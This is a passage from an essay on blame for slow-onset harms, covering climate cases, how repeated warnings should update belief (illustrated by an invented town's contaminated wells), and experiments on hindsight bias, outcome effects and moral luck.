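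Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf criticised his colleagues for saying too little about historical responsibility. But Julia Dehm writes in *The Evasion of Historical Responsibility?* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that his account of the facts also seems to date knowledge of the harm to the 1980s, which would arguably limit claims to the last forty years. Yusuf, who pressed hardest for attention to past emissions, may therefore agree with Nolte about when they became wrongful.

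Yusuf would not necessarily excuse earlier emitters. He also criticised the court for not addressing liability for harm from lawful conduct, which he thinks complements the rules on wrongful acts. Nolte replied, in effect, that international law currently has no general rule imposing such liability, though one could develop. Foster, in *What the Court has left for Later, including Liability*, suggests that such rules might one day cover emissions from before the cut-off date. Lawyers would then face the question of whether people should pay for harm they could not have foreseen, on which Shue and Kingston disagree.

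Foster expects that a court may eventually identify when states had, or should have had, sufficient knowledge of the harm. The words "should have had" would cover culpable ignorance, so a state could lose its excuse by failing to inquire. The date could also differ between states, because the court held that due diligence depends partly on a state's capabilities. A later tribunal could reasonably decide that the United States, whose president received a warning in 1965, should have known before a country with no climate scientists.

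## What repeated warnings add

Science advisers told the US government in 1965 that carbon dioxide might change the climate, and scientists gave governments similar warnings in 1979, 1985 and 1990. Repeating a warning can give people more reason to believe in the danger, and it can make those who fail to act more blameworthy. Either effect can occur without the other. If four reports all rest on the same measurements, the last three add no evidence to the first, but an official who received all four can hardly claim to have missed the warning.

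### Independent and restated warnings

Suppose the council in the invented town has reason to put the chance of poisoned wells at 5% before the engineer begins her survey in 1980. Suppose also that such a survey leads to a warning in 60% of towns where the danger is real and in 20% of towns where it is not. Among 1,000 such towns, 50 would be in danger, and 30 of those would receive a warning, as would 190 of the other 950. Of the 220 towns with a warning, 30 are in danger, so a warning raises the probability that this town's wells are poisoned to 30/220, or 13.6%.

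The calculation is quicker with odds. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and the rule is

odds after the warning = odds before it × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not).

The warning is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, so the odds become 3 to 19, again a probability of 13.6%. If other engineers do new surveys in 1990, 2000 and 2010 and each survey leads to a warning, the odds triple each time. If the later warnings only restate the first survey, the council learns nothing new about the wells and the odds stay at 3 to 19.

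| Year of warning | Sealing is worthwhile above | Probability if every survey is independent | Probability if later warnings restate the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 10% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 1990 | 13.3% | 32.1% | 13.6% |
| 2000 | 20% | 58.7% | 13.6% |
| 2010 | 40% | 81% | 13.6% |

If each warning comes from an independent survey, sealing the site is worth the cost at every date, even though sealing later prevents less of the harm. If the warnings are only restated, sealing is worthwhile in 1980 but only barely in 1990, when it costs 10 million and has an expected benefit of 10.2 million. By 2000 the expected benefit has fallen to 6.8 million, so the council is right not to seal the site even though it has heard the warning three times.

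That council should still try to find out more. A conclusive survey would have a 13.6% chance of leading it to spend 10 million and prevent 50 million in harm. A survey that could settle the matter in 2000 would be worth up to about 5.5 million.

Many warnings are only partly independent. Two engineers may take their own samples but rely on the same groundwater map, and if the map is wrong, both may be wrong. If each later survey multiplied the odds by 1.5 instead of 3, the probability would be 19.1% in 1990, 26.2% in 2000 and 34.8% in 2010. Sealing would then be justified in 1990 and 2000 but not in 2010. Two warnings are more independent if the second would probably have come out differently had the first been mistaken.

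The early warnings about asbestos do fairly well on this test, since Lucy Deane, Montague Murray and the French factory inspector had each learned about different workers. The early warnings about leaded petrol do less well. William Mansfield Clark in 1922 and Yandell Henderson in 1925 both predicted harm to the public before anyone had measured it, so Henderson's agreement added less than good measurements would have. Clair Patterson's work in 1965 added more, because he might have found that people carried only natural amounts of lead.

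A repeated warning also adds some evidence if the person repeating it has checked the original. By the time the IPCC repeated the Charney panel's estimate of future warming, many more scientists had had the chance to find a mistake in it.

Anyone who counts warnings should also count the surveys that found nothing. In this example, a survey is half as likely to find nothing if the danger is real as if it is not (40% against 80%), so each such survey halves the odds of danger. Four warnings and four such surveys would leave the probability of danger at 21%, well below the 40% needed to justify sealing in 2010. Newspapers are more likely to report the warnings than the surveys that found nothing, so the public may hear of four warnings and think the case is overwhelming.

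People may also become more confident in a claim when they hear it again. Vanderbilt University (2023) describes research in which the more often participants had seen a news headline, the truer they thought it was. A restated warning might therefore persuade a council even though it adds no evidence. Repeated assurances that a product is safe could work in the same way, and a manufacturer can usually afford to repeat its message more often than a scientist can.

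### Quiet years

Clean wells in 1990 are only weak evidence against the engineer's warning about 2020, because the wells would probably be clean in 1990 either way. If one real leak in ten would reach the wells within ten years, ten clean years lower the probability that the warning is right from 13.6% to 12.4%. This is just enough to change the decision in 1990, but only because the case was already close. The same observation would lower a probability of 81% only to 79%.

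Clean wells become stronger evidence against a leak as the predicted date approaches. If four in five leaks would have reached the wells by 2018, finding them clean that year would lower the probability of a leak from 81% to 46%.

The engineer may lose the council's trust long before then, because she will have no results to show for decades. Councillors who dismissed her in 1980 can point out every year that the water is fine. Their argument is easy to understand, but it takes some thought to see its flaw, which is that she never predicted bad water so soon. If she repeats the warning, they may count each repetition as another failed forecast.

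It would be reasonable to trust her somewhat less if she kept postponing the date, or if early signs she had predicted did not appear. She could protect herself by making a forecast that the council can check sooner. Suppose she says that solvent will probably show up by 1990 in a test borehole halfway between the factory and the wells. If there is an 80% chance of finding it there when the danger is real and a 5% chance when it is not, finding it would raise the probability that the danger is real from 13.6% to 72%, and not finding it would lower that probability to 3%. People could use the warming forecasts by Exxon's scientists in the same way, comparing them with measured temperatures long before most of the harm occurred.

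### The argument that blame grows with each warning

Many people would say that a government that ignored ten warnings is more to blame than one that ignored a single warning. The reasoning behind this might run as follows:

1. Ignorance of a danger excuses a failure to prevent the harm.
2. A credible warning removes that ignorance.
3. Each further warning removes more ignorance, or shows that those who ignore it do not care.

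It follows that blame grows with the number of warnings.

The first step needs an exception for culpable ignorance, because a council should not be excused for not knowing what was in letters it refused to open. With that exception the step is sound, unless the sceptics are right that people are rarely to blame even for this kind of ignorance.

The second step is only partly true, because a warning usually leaves people uncertain. After the 1980 survey, the council has evidence of a 13.6% chance that the wells will be poisoned. *Responsibility and blame*, by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, allows for this uncertainty by defining a person's degree of blame by what that person believed before acting. In its example of a firing squad, only one marksman has a live bullet. If a marksman thinks there is a 10% chance that he has it, his degree of blame for the death is 0.1, whether or not his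 shot killed.

If the council believed what the evidence supported, independent surveys would raise its degree of blame for leaving the site alone from 0.136 in 1980 to 0.81 in 2010. If the warnings were only restated, its blame would stay at 0.136 however many letters arrived, because the letters would add no new evidence.

Chockler and Halpern themselves point out that their definition has the awkward result of giving a degree of blame of zero to a marksman who is mistakenly certain that he does not have the live bullet. A council that dismissed the engineer as a crank would also escape blame, as it would on Peels's account. One could avoid this by using the probability that a reasonable council would have assigned. The definition as it stands also ignores the cost of the precaution, so at a probability of 5% it would assign the council a little blame for a decision that was right.

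Another way to measure how bad the decision was is by the expected benefit the council gave up, minus the cost of sealing. With independent surveys, leaving the site alone permanently gives up 3.6 million in 1980, 14.1 million in 1990, 19.3 million in 2000 and 10.3 million in 2010. By this measure, ignoring the fourth warning is a smaller mistake than ignoring the third because, although the danger is more certain in 2010, less of the harm can still be avoided.

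The third step is the weakest. Even when each warning brings new evidence, the first one or two may provide nearly all the reason to act. The survey of 1980 raises the probability above the 10% needed to justify sealing. Below about 28.6%, the council could still defend waiting ten years for a free and conclusive study. A second independent warning raises the probability to 32.1%, and then even such a study is not worth another ten-year wait. The third and fourth warnings do not change the right decision, because the council already had sufficient reason to act, but they can make it harder to think of refusal as an honest mistake.

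Repeating a warning can also add to blame by removing the excuse that nobody noticed it. Suppose a disorganised clerk loses 30% of the council's letters at random. The chance of losing a single letter is then 30%, but the chance of losing all four is less than 1%. If the clerk instead throws away everything from this engineer, none of her letters will arrive, however many she sends. Once the councillors have read and understood one letter, the only excuse that further copies might remove is that they forgot.

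Repeated refusal may also show that a council does not care about the people who drink the water. Each warning is another chance to reconsider, and someone who declines every chance seems worse than someone who made one bad decision. But repeating a refusal is not a sign of indifference if the council studied the first report carefully, reasonably found it weak, and has received no new evidence since. Otherwise anyone could put officials in the wrong just by writing to them often enough.

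The council's response to the warning is better evidence of its attitude. It could have asked another expert to check the measurements or explained why it rejected them. The Turner Brothers directors' attempt to suppress Doll's study is stronger evidence of disregard than many unanswered letters would be.

### Competing warnings and new officials

An official may have had hundreds of other warnings to consider. Suppose a small agency receives 200 a year and can examine 20 properly. If it passes over a warning after a brief but sensible look, it may not be to blame, even if the warning later proves right. Choosing the warnings that arrive most often would be a poor policy, because a campaign group or a company can repeat a claim as often as it likes, and Mazur found that publicity did not indicate whether a warning was true. New evidence is a better reason to move a warning up the list.

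This defence weakens over decades. At 20 a year, the agency can examine 600 warnings in thirty years, so it would have to explain why it never examined one that independent experts kept supporting. It could reasonably miss one report in a busy week, but it should have a way to notice when five experts report the same thing.

Officials also change, so the official people later judge may not be the one who received the warning. By 2010 the town has received four warnings, but it's possible that no councillor has heard more than one. It would be unfair to blame a councillor elected in 2008 for ignoring four warnings if earlier councils had destroyed the first three reports. But if the reports were in the files, the new councillor could have read them and had better evidence than anyone had in 1980.

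An institution can therefore receive many warnings while each of its members receives few. This is a reason to expect institutions to keep records and new officials to read them, but it doesn't justify blaming whoever is in office at the end as if they had received every warning themselves. Even when records are kept, people may overlook old ones, as the lawyers in the 1976 case on leaded petrol did.

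A change of officials can also remove an excuse. The council of 1980 might resist a second warning because accepting it would mean admitting a mistake, but a new council has no earlier decision of its own to defend.

### Experiments on people who were warned

People assign more responsibility to someone who was warned. Laughery, Laughery and colleagues (1998), in *Effects of Warnings on Responsibility Allocation*, gave American students short accounts of accidents and asked them to divide the responsibility among the manufacturer, the shop and the consumer. In one account, a pregnant woman takes ibuprofen for toothache and her baby is born with brain damage. Students gave the woman 91% of the responsibility if they read that the label had warned against taking it late in pregnancy, and 51% if they read about no such warning.

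The first experiment had only 29 participants, who each read about eight products. On average, they gave the consumer 94% of the responsibility with a warning and 68% without one. In a later experiment with 88 students and ten products, the difference was larger, 85% against 41%. How badly the person was hurt had little effect.

The results for obvious dangers are the closest evidence on what a second warning would add, because people already know that an axe can injure. In the first experiment, a warning raised the consumer's share of responsibility by 49 percentage points for fertiliser but only 5 for an axe. This suggests that telling people what they already know adds little to their responsibility. But students gave the axe's user 93% of the responsibility even without a warning, so the share had little room to rise.

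Laughery and colleagues also tested whether the quality of a warning affects how much responsibility people assign to consumers. The good warnings had pictures and colour and described the danger explicitly, while the poor ones were plain and vague. In one experiment, 71 students who each saw only one version assigned consumers 79% of the responsibility after a good warning, 76% after a poor one and 41% after none. Another 38 students, who saw both versions of every warning, assigned consumers 83% with the good ones and 69% with the poor ones. Seeing both may have led these students to guess what the researchers expected. Still, people who look back at a missed warning often have nothing to compare it with, so they may treat a vague warning almost as if it had been clear.

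These results may not carry over fully to governments. The shares had to add up to 100%, so a consumer's share could rise because students thought better of the manufacturer for giving a warning. With slow-onset harms, the warning more often comes from a scientist who had no part in creating the danger. The consumers had also mostly hurt themselves, whereas a council that leaves a site unsealed endangers other people.

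Knowing about a danger also makes a person seem more of a cause of the harm. The psychologist Elizabeth Gilbert and three colleagues reported three experiments on this in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* (2015). In one, Josh lends his car to Sarah, who has a serious accident. Participants rated Josh as more of a cause if he knew that the brakes were faulty. But if he had told Sarah about them, they rated him almost as low as when he hadn't known.

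In the other two experiments, Julia's lawnmower malfunctions and destroys her own prize tulips. Participants rated her as more of a cause if a mechanic had told her that the mower was prone to malfunctions. In one of these experiments, they first listed four ways the tulips could have survived. When Julia knew about the fault, the ways they listed were more within her control, which partly explained the higher ratings.

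Gilbert thinks people also blame a person more when they see that person as a cause, but the experiments measured only judgments of causation. If the result for Josh extends to blame, an official who passes a warning on to people who can act may avoid much of the criticism that an official who keeps quiet would face.

In *Judgments of cause and blame* (Lagnado and Channon, 2008), participants read about sequences of events that ended badly. They rated an action as more causal and more blameworthy when its result was highly foreseeable, and they gave later events higher ratings than earlier ones. If people judge councils in the same way, they may blame the 2010 council more than the 1980 council, even though the 1980 council could have prevented four times as much harm.

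One result seems to conflict with these. Mandel (2009), in *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm*, asked 80 students about a drunk teenager who drives a truck through a junction and seriously injures another driver. The more the students saw the teenager's driving as the cause, the more they blamed him, but how predictable they thought the outcome was did not help explain their blame. This may be partly because the question asked whether such driving was predictive of a future accident, not whether he should have foreseen this one. The finding is also consistent with the others if knowledge affects blame mainly by making someone seem more of a cause, as Gilbert's work suggests.

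Avoiding a warning does not seem to reduce blame. In *The causal role of counterfactuals in responsibility ascriptions to ignorant agents* (Kovacevic, Kominsky and colleagues, 2025), 300 people read stories such as one about Rose, who parks in a space reserved for disabled people and causes a man to miss his weekly therapy. Participants held her about equally responsible whether she knew the space was reserved or did not know but could have found out by reading a sign. They held her less responsible if checking meant waiting for an attendant to return from lunch, and less still if somebody had moved the sign and she had no way of knowing. The ease of checking may therefore matter to later judges as much as whether the official knew.

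No published experiment appears to have tested how blame changes with the number of warnings someone ignored. The closest research is on "crisis history", meaning an organisation's previous crises. Communication researchers expect such a history to make people hold the organisation more responsible for a new crisis. In an experiment with 174 students, reported in *Crisis history tellers matter*, Eaddy and Jin (2018) found that hearing about past crises from the media could make people think an organisation had more control over the present one. Hearing about a bad history from the media could also make them angrier. Eaddy and Jin noted that few studies had examined crisis history, and Eaddy adds in *Unearthing the Facets of Crisis History in Crisis Communication* that existing work treats it too simply.

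A disaster can serve as a warning, and a later one can change how people judge the response to the first. Jong studied the two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max. Boeing's responsibility for the first crash was not clear-cut at the time, but people reinterpreted it because of what emerged after the second. This is a single case, and the second crash also brought new information, so it cannot show the effect of repetition alone.

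On Gilbert's account, blame might keep rising with each repeated warning, because each one gives people another point at which they can imagine an official acting differently. The results for axes and other obvious dangers suggest that blame would soon level off. Repetition may also dull people's outrage. In the research that Vanderbilt University describes, people who saw repeated headlines about wrongdoing felt less anger and judged it less unethical than when the headlines were new, with the largest change between the first and second viewing. A public that has read for thirty years about officials ignoring a danger might therefore judge them less harshly than one that has just found out. But the participants read repeatedly about the same wrongdoing, not about someone who ignored repeated warnings.

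A simple, direct test would have participants read about an official who ignores either one warning or four. Some of those who read about four would learn that the later warnings brought new evidence, and others that the later warnings only restated the first. If restated warnings raised blame as much as warnings with new evidence, even when the official had clearly read and understood the first, people would be basing blame on the number of warnings rather than the evidence in them.

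## Hindsight and the effect of a known outcome

In most of the experiments on warnings, participants already knew that something had gone wrong when they judged the person who was warned. People who look back at a missed warning know this too, and this knowledge can affect their verdict in two ways. They may think the harm was easier to foresee than it was, which is hindsight bias. They may also judge a decision more harshly than if it had ended well, which psychologists call the outcome effect. Hindsight bias is a mistake about probability, but philosophers disagree about whether the outcome effect is always a mistake.

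### How an old warning comes to stand out

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975, in a paper that a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students read about unfamiliar events, such as an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. GreaterWrong's *Hindsight bias* describes how four groups each read a different outcome: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. A fifth group read no outcome. All the students then estimated what probability they would have given each outcome beforehand.

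Students gave a higher probability to whichever ending they had read. At most one of the four endings was true, so most of these students could not have been learning from what happened. Students also changed their minds about which facts in the account were relevant. In further experiments, people who knew the outcome overestimated what they would have known without it and what others had known. PSNet's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005) calls the result "creeping determinism", a tendency to see whatever happened as relatively inevitable.

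FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the work in Fischhoff's 1975 paper and one success, a study with 890 participants. But the case for hindsight bias no longer depends on that paper. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, cites two reviews of later studies, one pooling 122 and the other 95. The first concluded that the bias occurs under some conditions, and the second looked at what makes it stronger or weaker. The size of the bias in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to its size in another.

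Fischhoff took the idea of hindsight bias partly from Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book about Pearl Harbor, which he credits in *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his own papers. Wohlstetter described how people blamed Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the fleet there, for missing signals that had been buried in noise before the attack. Many messages in 1941 pointed to other places or to nothing at all, but after the attack people focused on the few that pointed to Hawaii.

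Old warnings about slow-onset harms stand out once the outcome is known. After a harm, an inquiry searches the archive and finds the report that predicted it, but nobody holds an inquiry into warnings that came to nothing. Inquiry reports therefore omit these warnings, as collections of missed warnings do.

People may also forget how seriously they once took a danger that never arrived. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*, cite a study in which Americans estimated the risk of terrorism. After a year without an incident, they remembered their estimates as lower than they had been. A public that forgets its false alarms in this way will overestimate how easily officials could have distinguished them from the well-founded warning.

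### The bridge experiment

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether hindsight changes people's verdicts on a precaution. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Boats do not use the river in winter, so the city has to decide whether to pay an operator to watch the bridge during those months. If ice or debris lodges under it, the river may flood, and an operator could prevent this by raising the bridge. The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1 million of damage. The instructions applied the Hand formula, so the students only had to decide whether the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

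Twenty-five of the students heard a recording of a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. The other 51 heard a trial. In the trial, the city had decided against an operator, and in the first winter a loose barge and blocks of ice had dammed the river and flooded a bakery. These students had to decide whether the city was at fault, using only what it could have known when it made the decision. The witnesses gave nearly identical evidence in both versions.

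Six of the 25 students at the hearing (24%) would have hired the operator. At the trial, 29 of 51 students (56.9%) found the city at fault for not hiring one. Students at the trial also estimated a higher yearly chance of a flood.

Both groups saw a memorandum in which an engineer on the city's Disaster Preparedness Commission explained how ice or debris could cause a flood and recommended that the city consider a winter operator. The commission's chairman then attacked the engineer as "overzealous". Three quarters of the students who did not know about the flood decided against the precaution after reading this warning. But the experiment had no version without the memorandum, so it cannot show whether a warning makes hindsight bias stronger or weaker.

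The other evidence arguably supported the city. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years. Even if all five would have brought a flood with the new bridge in place, the yearly chance would have been about 8.3%, below the 10% threshold. Sixty years is too short a record to rule out a true chance above that threshold, so hiring the operator would not have been foolish. Still, most students at the trial condemned the city for a decision that was at least reasonable.

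Warning people about hindsight did not help. The judge told 25 of the students at the trial that hindsight is always 20/20, and asked them to think of all the ways in which events might have turned out differently. Of these students, 56.0% found the city at fault, against 57.7% of those who did not hear the instruction. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that a similar method had worked in earlier experiments that required participants to state reasons why something else might have happened. The students in the bridge experiment could ignore the request.

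The sample was small, so the 33-percentage-point gap between the hearing and the trial has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 11 to 54. The result for the instruction is even less certain, because a study with about 25 people in each group could easily have missed a real 20-point drop in findings of fault. The participants were also students who decided alone, without the discussion a jury would have. Unlike a planning meeting, a trial may prompt people to look for someone to blame.

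Kamin and Rachlinski also raise the possibility that the students at the hearing were the ones who misjudged the risk, because people may underestimate dangers that have not yet occurred. In that case, hindsight would partly correct an earlier error, but it would still be unfair to the city, which under the law should be judged by what seemed reasonable beforehand.

Professional training does not seem to remove the problem. *Hindsight Evidence* cites a study of administrative law judges who considered a shop's detention of a Black teenager. The judges were more likely to say the shop had improperly detained him because of his race if he turned out to have stolen nothing.

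### From probability to blame

A bad outcome could increase blame directly, or indirectly, by making the harm seem more likely and the person who risked it more careless. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, tried to separate these explanations in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In the first, 169 Americans read about Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer who houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. This year she decides that there will be no flood and spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens for the workers. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a sudden downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

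In the second version, nobody had seen the downpour coming. Even so, its readers thought a flood had been more likely and that Ms Russel had weaker reasons for not expecting one. They also rated her as more negligent, blamed her more, by 0.70 standard deviations, and wanted to punish her more, by 1.18. Perceived probability and negligence accounted for nearly all of the effect on blame but only about a third of the effect on punishment.

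To find out whether people think the outcome ought to count, Kneer and Skoczeń had another 84 participants read both versions side by side. More than 60% blamed the two farmers equally. When they repeated the experiment with a story about a driver who speeds through a junction, 86% blamed the lucky and unlucky drivers equally. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that most people do not believe the outcome should affect blame, and that the outcome effect is therefore a bias by people's own standards. But some participants may have assigned equal blame to seem consistent, since they could see that the two versions differed only in their endings. Only about half of all participants punished the two people equally in each story.

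Kneer and Skoczeń then tested three remedies. Some participants estimated the probability of a flood before they learned the outcome. Others read both possible endings before learning which one had occurred. A third group read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more people blamed and punished Ms Russel after a flood than after a dry season.

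| Remedy | Extra blame | Extra punishment |
|---|---|---|
| None, first experiment | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| None, later repeat | 0.94 | 1.22 |
| Estimating the probability first | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Reading both endings | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Expert states the probability | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Asking people to estimate the probability first was the weakest remedy. When Kneer and Skoczeń pooled both stories, it had no significant effect on how much the outcome changed blame, while the other two did. After the expert's statement, people gave about the same probability of a flood whether or not one had happened. More than half still put it above 5%, so some had either missed the expert's figure or did not believe it.

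The expert's statement is an imperfect remedy because the expert may be wrong. Kneer and Skoczeń themselves want courts to choose expert witnesses carefully because these witnesses have so much influence. With slow-onset harms, an expert who estimates in 2020 how likely the harm looked in 1980 also knows what happened and may suffer from hindsight bias. An estimate written in 1980 would be more reliable in this respect.

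Reading a second ending worked better than the judge's request in the bridge experiment, perhaps because participants did not have to imagine the ending themselves. What people imagine also matters. In *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation*, participants who listed ways a harm could have been prevented saw a person who knew of the danger as more of a cause. Someone who wants to judge an official fairly should therefore imagine the same decision with a lucky ending, as well as the decision the official ought to have made.

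### The part played by carelessness

Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) give carelessness a larger role in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*. They used a story in which Peter Garmess comes home, hears noises upstairs and kills a man he takes for a burglar. The man turns out to be either a burglar or his daughter's boyfriend, who had a key. Among 300 participants, mostly British, those who read about the boyfriend gave Garmess 2 points more punishment and 1.1 points more blame, on scales from 0 to 10, than those who read about the burglar. They also thought he had been more negligent, which accounted for almost all of the difference in punishment and blame.

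In a second experiment, with 241 people, the burglar escaped unharmed but the boyfriend died. Garmess had a gun, a bat or no weapon. In the unarmed version he only called out, and the boyfriend was startled and fell down the stairs. When Garmess was armed, participants judged him much more harshly if the boyfriend died. When he was unarmed, they gave him little blame or punishment, and the outcome made no significant difference. Most participants punished him severely only if he had been careless and somebody had died.

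If people judge officials in the same way, evidence of care should protect an official from much of the outcome effect. A council that had the engineer's measurements checked and recorded its reasons for not sealing the site could show that it had taken the danger seriously. Such records matter because people do not assume that someone was careful. Nobes and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants who learned nothing about how careful a person had been judged her to be just as negligent as did participants who read that she had been careless.

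Some psychologists, including Mark Alicke, think people first want to blame whoever caused a bad outcome and then call that person negligent to justify it. Nobes and colleagues accept that their statistical analysis alone cannot rule this out. But they also varied how carefully Garmess behaved, and this changed people's judgements even when the outcome stayed the same. Carelessness therefore has some influence of its own, though a wish to blame may still exaggerate it.

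The severity of a harm seems to affect blame less than whether the harm happens at all. Nobes and colleagues cite a review that found an average correlation of 0.17 between the severity of an outcome and blame, so severity explained about 3% of the differences in blame. This fits the experiments on warning labels, in which the seriousness of the injury hardly affected how much responsibility students assigned to the consumer.

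### Blame before and after a disaster

The severity of a harm matters more when people compare different kinds of disaster. McGraw and colleagues asked 111 Princeton students how much they would blame the US government for failing to prevent various terrorist attacks. On a scale from 0 to 6, they gave 3.50 for an attack with a hijacked plane and 2.90 for one with a truck bomb, although both attacks would kill the same number of people. Later in the session, they rated the truck bomb as more likely. Across all the attacks, the students' ratings of likelihood were almost unrelated to their ratings of blame.

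McGraw and colleagues found a similar pattern among members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose profession is to weigh consequences by their probability. Some members rated how likely each of 14 attacks was, and others rated how much they would blame the government for it. All then said how much priority each attack should have in the budget. Priorities correlated much more strongly with blame (0.63 on average) than with likelihood (0.23).

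In the last of their studies, with 180 adults, some participants saw 12 attacks ranked by likelihood and believed the ranking came from experts. Those who set budget priorities gave more priority to the likelier attacks. Those who said how much they would blame the government after an attack ignored the ranking. This seems to conflict with the farm story, in which an expert's figure did reduce the effect of the outcome on blame. The results may differ because a ranking shows only which attacks are more likely than others, while a figure of 5% shows that the danger was small. The terrorism study also had only about 18 people in each group.

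After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, said "I don't think anybody could have predicted" that hijackers would use a plane as a missile. The study by McGraw and colleagues suggests that this defence does little to reduce blame even when it is true. Rice's claim was also factually weak, since the government knew about the hijackers who had meant to crash a plane into the Eiffel Tower.

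McGraw and colleagues describe the result as a dilemma for officials, who can prevent either the attacks that pose the greatest risk or the ones for which the public would blame them most. Officials responsible for slow-onset harms may face a similar choice. If blame depends on how upsetting a disaster is, an official who mainly wants to avoid blame will spend money on preventing sudden, shocking events before dealing with contaminated groundwater, even where the groundwater would hurt more people.

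People also blame leaders for disasters that almost happened. *When are leaders blamed for bad events that never happened?* (Roese, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,927 Americans judged Presidents Trump and Biden for imagined catastrophes, such as a North Korean nuclear attack. Participants blamed a president more when they read that the catastrophe had come close to happening than when they read that it had been a distant possibility. The difference was larger for the president they opposed. *Polarized imagination* (Epstude, Effron and Roese, 2022) had reported the same partisan pattern.

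It can be reasonable to blame somebody for a near miss, because coming close to disaster suggests that the risk was high. But both groups of partisans were judging the same imagined events, so loyalty rather than evidence must have influenced at least some of them. Kellogg Insight's *When Disaster Almost Strikes, Who Takes the Heat?* (2026) adds that loyalty did not affect praise in the same way, as participants praised the president they supported no more than the one they opposed for catastrophes that had not happened.

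Near misses are hard to see when harm builds up slowly. If a layer of clay happens to stop the solvent just short of the town's wells, nobody will know how close it came unless somebody drills a borehole. Without that evidence, the council that ignored the engineer will escape blame, and people may remember her warning as a false alarm.

### Moral luck

Suppose two towns receive the same report in 1980, with evidence of a 13.6% chance that their wells will be poisoned, and both councils, without a good reason, refuse to seal the site. Solvent from the site reaches the wells in only one town. The councils made the same mistake, and neither had any control over where the solvent went. Should people blame the council whose wells were poisoned more than the other?

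The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams used the term "moral luck" for cases in which our judgment of people depends on things they could not control. Nagel's example is a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop in time, he is to blame for a death. If no child appears, he is guilty of a minor lapse, though he has behaved in the same way. Many people seem to think that he deserves more blame if the child dies, but this is inconsistent with the principle, which most people accept, that nobody is to blame for what they could not control.

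One answer is to keep the principle of control and treat the extra blame as a mistake. But as Nagel saw, it is hard to know where to stop applying the principle, because luck affects much more than outcomes. A councillor who retired in 1979 never had the chance to ignore the engineer, and might have ignored her too. If applied strictly, the principle would require people to blame him as much as the councillors who did ignore her, or to excuse them all.

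Kneer and Skoczeń think there is not much of a puzzle, because most of their participants blamed the lucky and the unlucky person equally once they saw both. This is good evidence about what people believe, but it doesn't show whether they are right, because a majority can be wrong. About a quarter of participants across the two comparison experiments did see a difference.

Separating the different verdicts makes the problem easier. The two councils' decisions were equally mistaken, but if the first council's refusal caused the harm, it may owe compensation that the second does not, since only the first has victims. Michael Zimmerman argues that an unlucky person is to blame for more things than a lucky one without being more to blame. On this view, the councils are equally to blame, but the first is to blame for the poisoned water as well as for its decision.

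As suggested in the discussion of apologies, a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own has reason to acknowledge it to the family. Williams adds that the driver will, and should, feel a kind of regret that a bystander does not.

Punishing people according to outcomes may also have practical advantages. Punishing only those who cause harm is cheaper than investigating every careless decision, and it may still deter carelessness. But this works poorly for slow-onset harms, because the decision-makers have often retired or died by the time anyone knows the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski have the opposite worry, that people who expect harsh verdicts in hindsight will spend more on safety than it is worth. That is a greater danger for the owner of a bridge that might flood next winter than for a council whose mistake will not become apparent for forty years.

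### When the outcome is evidence

Bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good ones do, so an outcome can be evidence of how good a decision was, and it is not always a bias to think worse of a decision after it ends badly. *Hindsight Evidence* argues that American courts exclude evidence of outcomes too often. Its main example is *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), in which a police officer had shot a driver who reached into his coat. The officer said the driver moved quickly, as if going for a weapon, but other witnesses disputed this. A majority of the appeals court held that the jury should not consider the later discovery that the driver was unarmed, because the officer had not known this when he fired. The dissenting judges thought it could help the jury decide how the driver had moved, since a man with no gun is less likely to move as if he were drawing one.

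The essay's general rule is that an outcome supports one side to the extent that it is more likely on that side's account than on the other's. The same reasoning applies to how far a new warning should raise the probability of a danger. Suppose the town's records have burned, and historians know only that the council rejected a warning and that the wells were later poisoned. Suppose also that half of all councils are careful and reject only warnings with a 5% chance of being right, while the other half are careless and reject warnings with a 30% chance. Poisoned wells are then six times as likely if the council was careless, so the historians should conclude that it was careless with a probability of six in seven, or about 86%.

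If the engineer's measurements and the minutes of the council's discussion survive, the historians can judge directly how strong the warning was and how carefully the council considered it. The state of the wells in 2020 then adds little or nothing to the case against the council, unless the records are incomplete or unreliable.

A single outcome is also weak evidence about the probability of an event. In the bridge experiment, the river had been dangerously high in five of 60 years. Adding the year of the flood makes it six of 61, or 9.8%, still just below the threshold for hiring an operator. A series of outcomes can be much more informative. If a council dismissed twenty unrelated warnings as having a 5% chance each and six came true, its estimates were almost certainly too low. If they had been right, six or more warnings would come true only about once in 3,000 such series.

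Nobes and colleagues think much of the outcome effect may be reasonable in a similar way. They cite Monroe and Malle, who found that people systematically revise their blame when they get new information about what caused a harm and what the person was thinking. In the story of Garmess, readers may at first assume, as he does, that the man upstairs is a burglar. When they learn that the man was the daughter's boyfriend, they realise that Garmess should have considered this possibility. They have learned something about the risk he took, even though he could not have known who the man was.

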